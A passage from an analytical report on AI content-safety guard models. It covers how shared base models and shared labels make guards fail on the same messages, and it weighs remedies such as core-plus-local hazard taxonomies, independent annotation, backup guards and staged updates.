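Deployers can't assume that a guard will enforce a rule just because it accepts one. Even in slow mode, which takes about seven seconds per item, SingGuard missed 43% of the content that only a new rule prohibited. In the companion-chat test by Liao and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed more than half of the harmful items even with the companion rules.

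Companies that write custom rules also still share the underlying classifier. DynaGuard started from Qwen3, as Qwen3Guard did, and half of its main training data came from four existing safety datasets, including WildGuard's. Two companies could write completely different policies for it, and it could still fail on the same coded slang for both. Developers can vary the base model too. Hoover and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 and raised average F1 on the new rules by 21 and 36 points respectively, though all of these guards would still share GPT-4o's labels.

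### A common core with local additions

A hazard taxonomy could have a small core that everyone tests and reports, such as weapons and child sexual exploitation, plus categories that each deployer adds for its own users. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard that works this way. It has 28 default categories, and a deployer can add to them or change their scope through instructions, without retraining the guard.

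Official rules can supply part of the core. Waibl and colleagues took three of their 11 categories from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They drew the other eight from a review of existing taxonomies.

Companies in specialised fields need to add their own checks to shared standards. On test items that Kang and colleagues based on American Bar Association rules, Llama Guard 2 caught an average of 66% across the risk categories, Amazon's Bedrock service caught 46% and Microsoft's Azure service caught none. A law firm that relied on a general-purpose safety classifier would miss many of the problems that matter in its profession.

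Local categories could also make the common list quicker to fix. The maker of a companion app could have added a category for delusions in mid-2025 without waiting for MLCommons to agree. If several companies added the same category and found it useful, MLCommons would have examples and test results to use when it next revised the list.

This approach has two drawbacks. A new category often needs new training examples as well as a new definition, and a small deployer may not have any. Deployers can also remove protection by accident, because a policy-adaptive guard may label a harm safe if the active rules don't mention it. A company that replaces the default list with its refund policy could end up with a guard that ignores bomb-making. The software could prevent this by keeping the core categories on unless the deployer deliberately removes one.

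### The same definitions with separate labels

Two developers can use the same definition of hate speech but collect their own messages and hire their own annotators. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes conflicting labels to differences between policies, and a shared definition reduces those differences. Separate annotation makes it less likely that every guard model learns the same error from one mistaken label.

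*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) shows that wrong labels and policy differences are both common. Its developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an early version of their guard and attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong labels in the test data and 18.1% to differences in policy. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100%.) Shared definitions could remove many of the policy differences but not the wrong labels.

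Many developers now use language models as annotators, which can bring the shared errors back. For some of SingGuard's training data, several models from different companies labelled each message, and the developers kept a message only if the models agreed. This removes many erratic mistakes, but not mistakes that all the models make.

The test messages can also favour one family of models. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral-based model to write some of their test messages, and a small Mistral model scored about 97%. Its score dropped to 94% after another model paraphrased those messages, while no other system's score changed much.

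Cohen and colleagues prove how much separate data can reduce shared errors. Suppose a classifier trained on a random dataset has a 20% chance of getting a particular message wrong. If three developers each collect a full dataset independently, the chance that all three classifiers get it wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

With only one dataset, developers can still train several classifiers by changing the random choices made during training, such as the order of examples. This helps if the error depends on those choices. Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for training methods that are stable, meaning that with the random choices fixed, two datasets from the same source lead to the same verdict on any given message with probability at least 1 − ρ. If one classifier gets the message wrong with probability q, which must be below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets

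P(all k classifiers are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three classifiers fail together at most 0.8% of the time on at least 90% of datasets. On the rest, they may fail together more often. Stable methods also need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend collecting more data and dividing it among the classifiers unless there is another reason to want stability.

Retraining doesn't help if the dataset lacks the necessary examples. In the earlier case of a group that writes one message in 10,000, a dataset needs about 46,000 messages to have a 99% chance of including at least one from the group, and about 69,000 to have a 99.9% chance. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

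Sharing a base model also limits how much guards' failures differ. Suppose half of all possible base models give a guard a 2% chance of missing a certain message, and the other half give it a 38% chance. Three guards built on independently chosen base models would all miss the message 0.8% of the time, but three built on the same base model would all miss it 2.7% of the time, even with separate fine-tuning data. Developers who want guards to fail differently may therefore need to vary the base model as well as the labels.

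These proofs assume that every message has one fixed correct label and that the training data come from the same source as the messages the classifier will classify. Neither assumption quite holds for guards, since people dispute labels and attackers choose unusual messages. The proofs show what separate data can achieve under favourable conditions, but they don't predict how much existing guards would improve.

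### Versions, spare suppliers and incident reports

A developer can limit the damage from a shared guard by numbering its versions and letting customers stay on an old one while they test the new one. The closure of Perspective is a reason to also keep a backup guard from another supplier. A backup untested on the product's traffic may block far too much on its first day, so the deployer should run it in the background on a sample of messages. At the price Waibl and colleagues report for Qwen3Guard, checking 1% of a million prompts would cost about $1.30. Paying people to review the cases where the two guards disagree would cost much more, but it would also reveal misses by the main guard.

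Developers can then train classifiers on reported failures, though a hasty fix may make a classifier worse. HaloGuard 2.0's developers first tried to reduce wrongful blocks by relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the wrongful-block rate, but the share of harmful answers the guard caught fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe. The developers then paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, similar in wording and length, so that the guard had to learn what made the unsafe answer harmful.

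If many companies had installed the first repair at once, they would all have had the same new weakness. Releasing updates in stages gives the first users time to notice such a weakness before other companies install the update. Some of the errors that guided the second repair came from the benchmarks the developers use for evaluation, so new incidents would test that repair better.

If an incident reveals a harm that no category covers, developers need to report it to whoever maintains the categories.

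### The case against forced diversity

A regulator could go further and cap the share of deployers that use any one guard, as Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. A cap could easily make safeguards worse, because a small company may be choosing between a free shared guard and no guard, and a guard that misses 10% of harmful messages is much better than none. ROOST, a non-profit launched in 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, develops free, open-source safety tools largely so that smaller companies don't each have to build their own.

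Weaker alternatives can even increase shared failures. Suppose every deployer uses a guard that misses 5% of harmful messages, and a cap forces half of them to switch to one that misses 15%. The average miss rate doubles to 10%. Even if the two guards' misses are independent, the chance that two randomly chosen deployers both miss the same message rises from 5% to about 5.4%, because any two deployers with the weaker guard miss the same 15% of messages.

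Separate guards also take more work to repair. Someone who finds a new way around a shared guard can report it to one developer, whose fix protects every user. With ten separate guards, ten developers would each have to reproduce the problem, label examples and test a fix. Auditors also need common tests to compare companies, but companies can take the same tests while using different guards, just as car makers put very different cars through the same crash tests.

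Premise 5 is therefore much stronger as advice to a company with a high-risk product than as a rule for the whole market. Such a company can cheaply add a good second guard and test whether it catches what the first one misses. A market-wide rule would need evidence that the available guards are similarly accurate and fail on different messages. Waibl and colleagues found some evidence that guards are similarly accurate on ordinary harmful prompts, but nobody has yet shown that the leading guards fail on different messages.

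### Who could act

MLCommons and other standards bodies could publish a stable core of hazard categories, mark which categories are optional, and ask anyone who tests several guards to report how often each pair misses the same item. Testers usually already have the item-by-item verdicts needed to calculate this. Waibl and colleagues, for instance, needed them to compare systems statistically.

Platforms that offer guards could list each one's version, base model and main sources of labels. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives such details for several classifiers, including HarmBench's judge, which started from Llama 2 and learned from GPT-4's labels. With such a list, a company that filters with the original Llama Guard could see that its guard and HarmBench's judge belong to the same model family, and choose a different judge.

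Auditors could ask for people to review messages that the company's guard passed, because another automatic judge may make the same mistakes. They could also ask to see the backup guard working.

Governments can require companies to control particular hazards without telling them which classifier to use. The EU's code of practice names risks in this way. Governments could also address shared failures directly by requiring companies to measure what their classifiers miss, using a judge unrelated to those classifiers. A list of approved classifiers, however, could push companies towards the same few.
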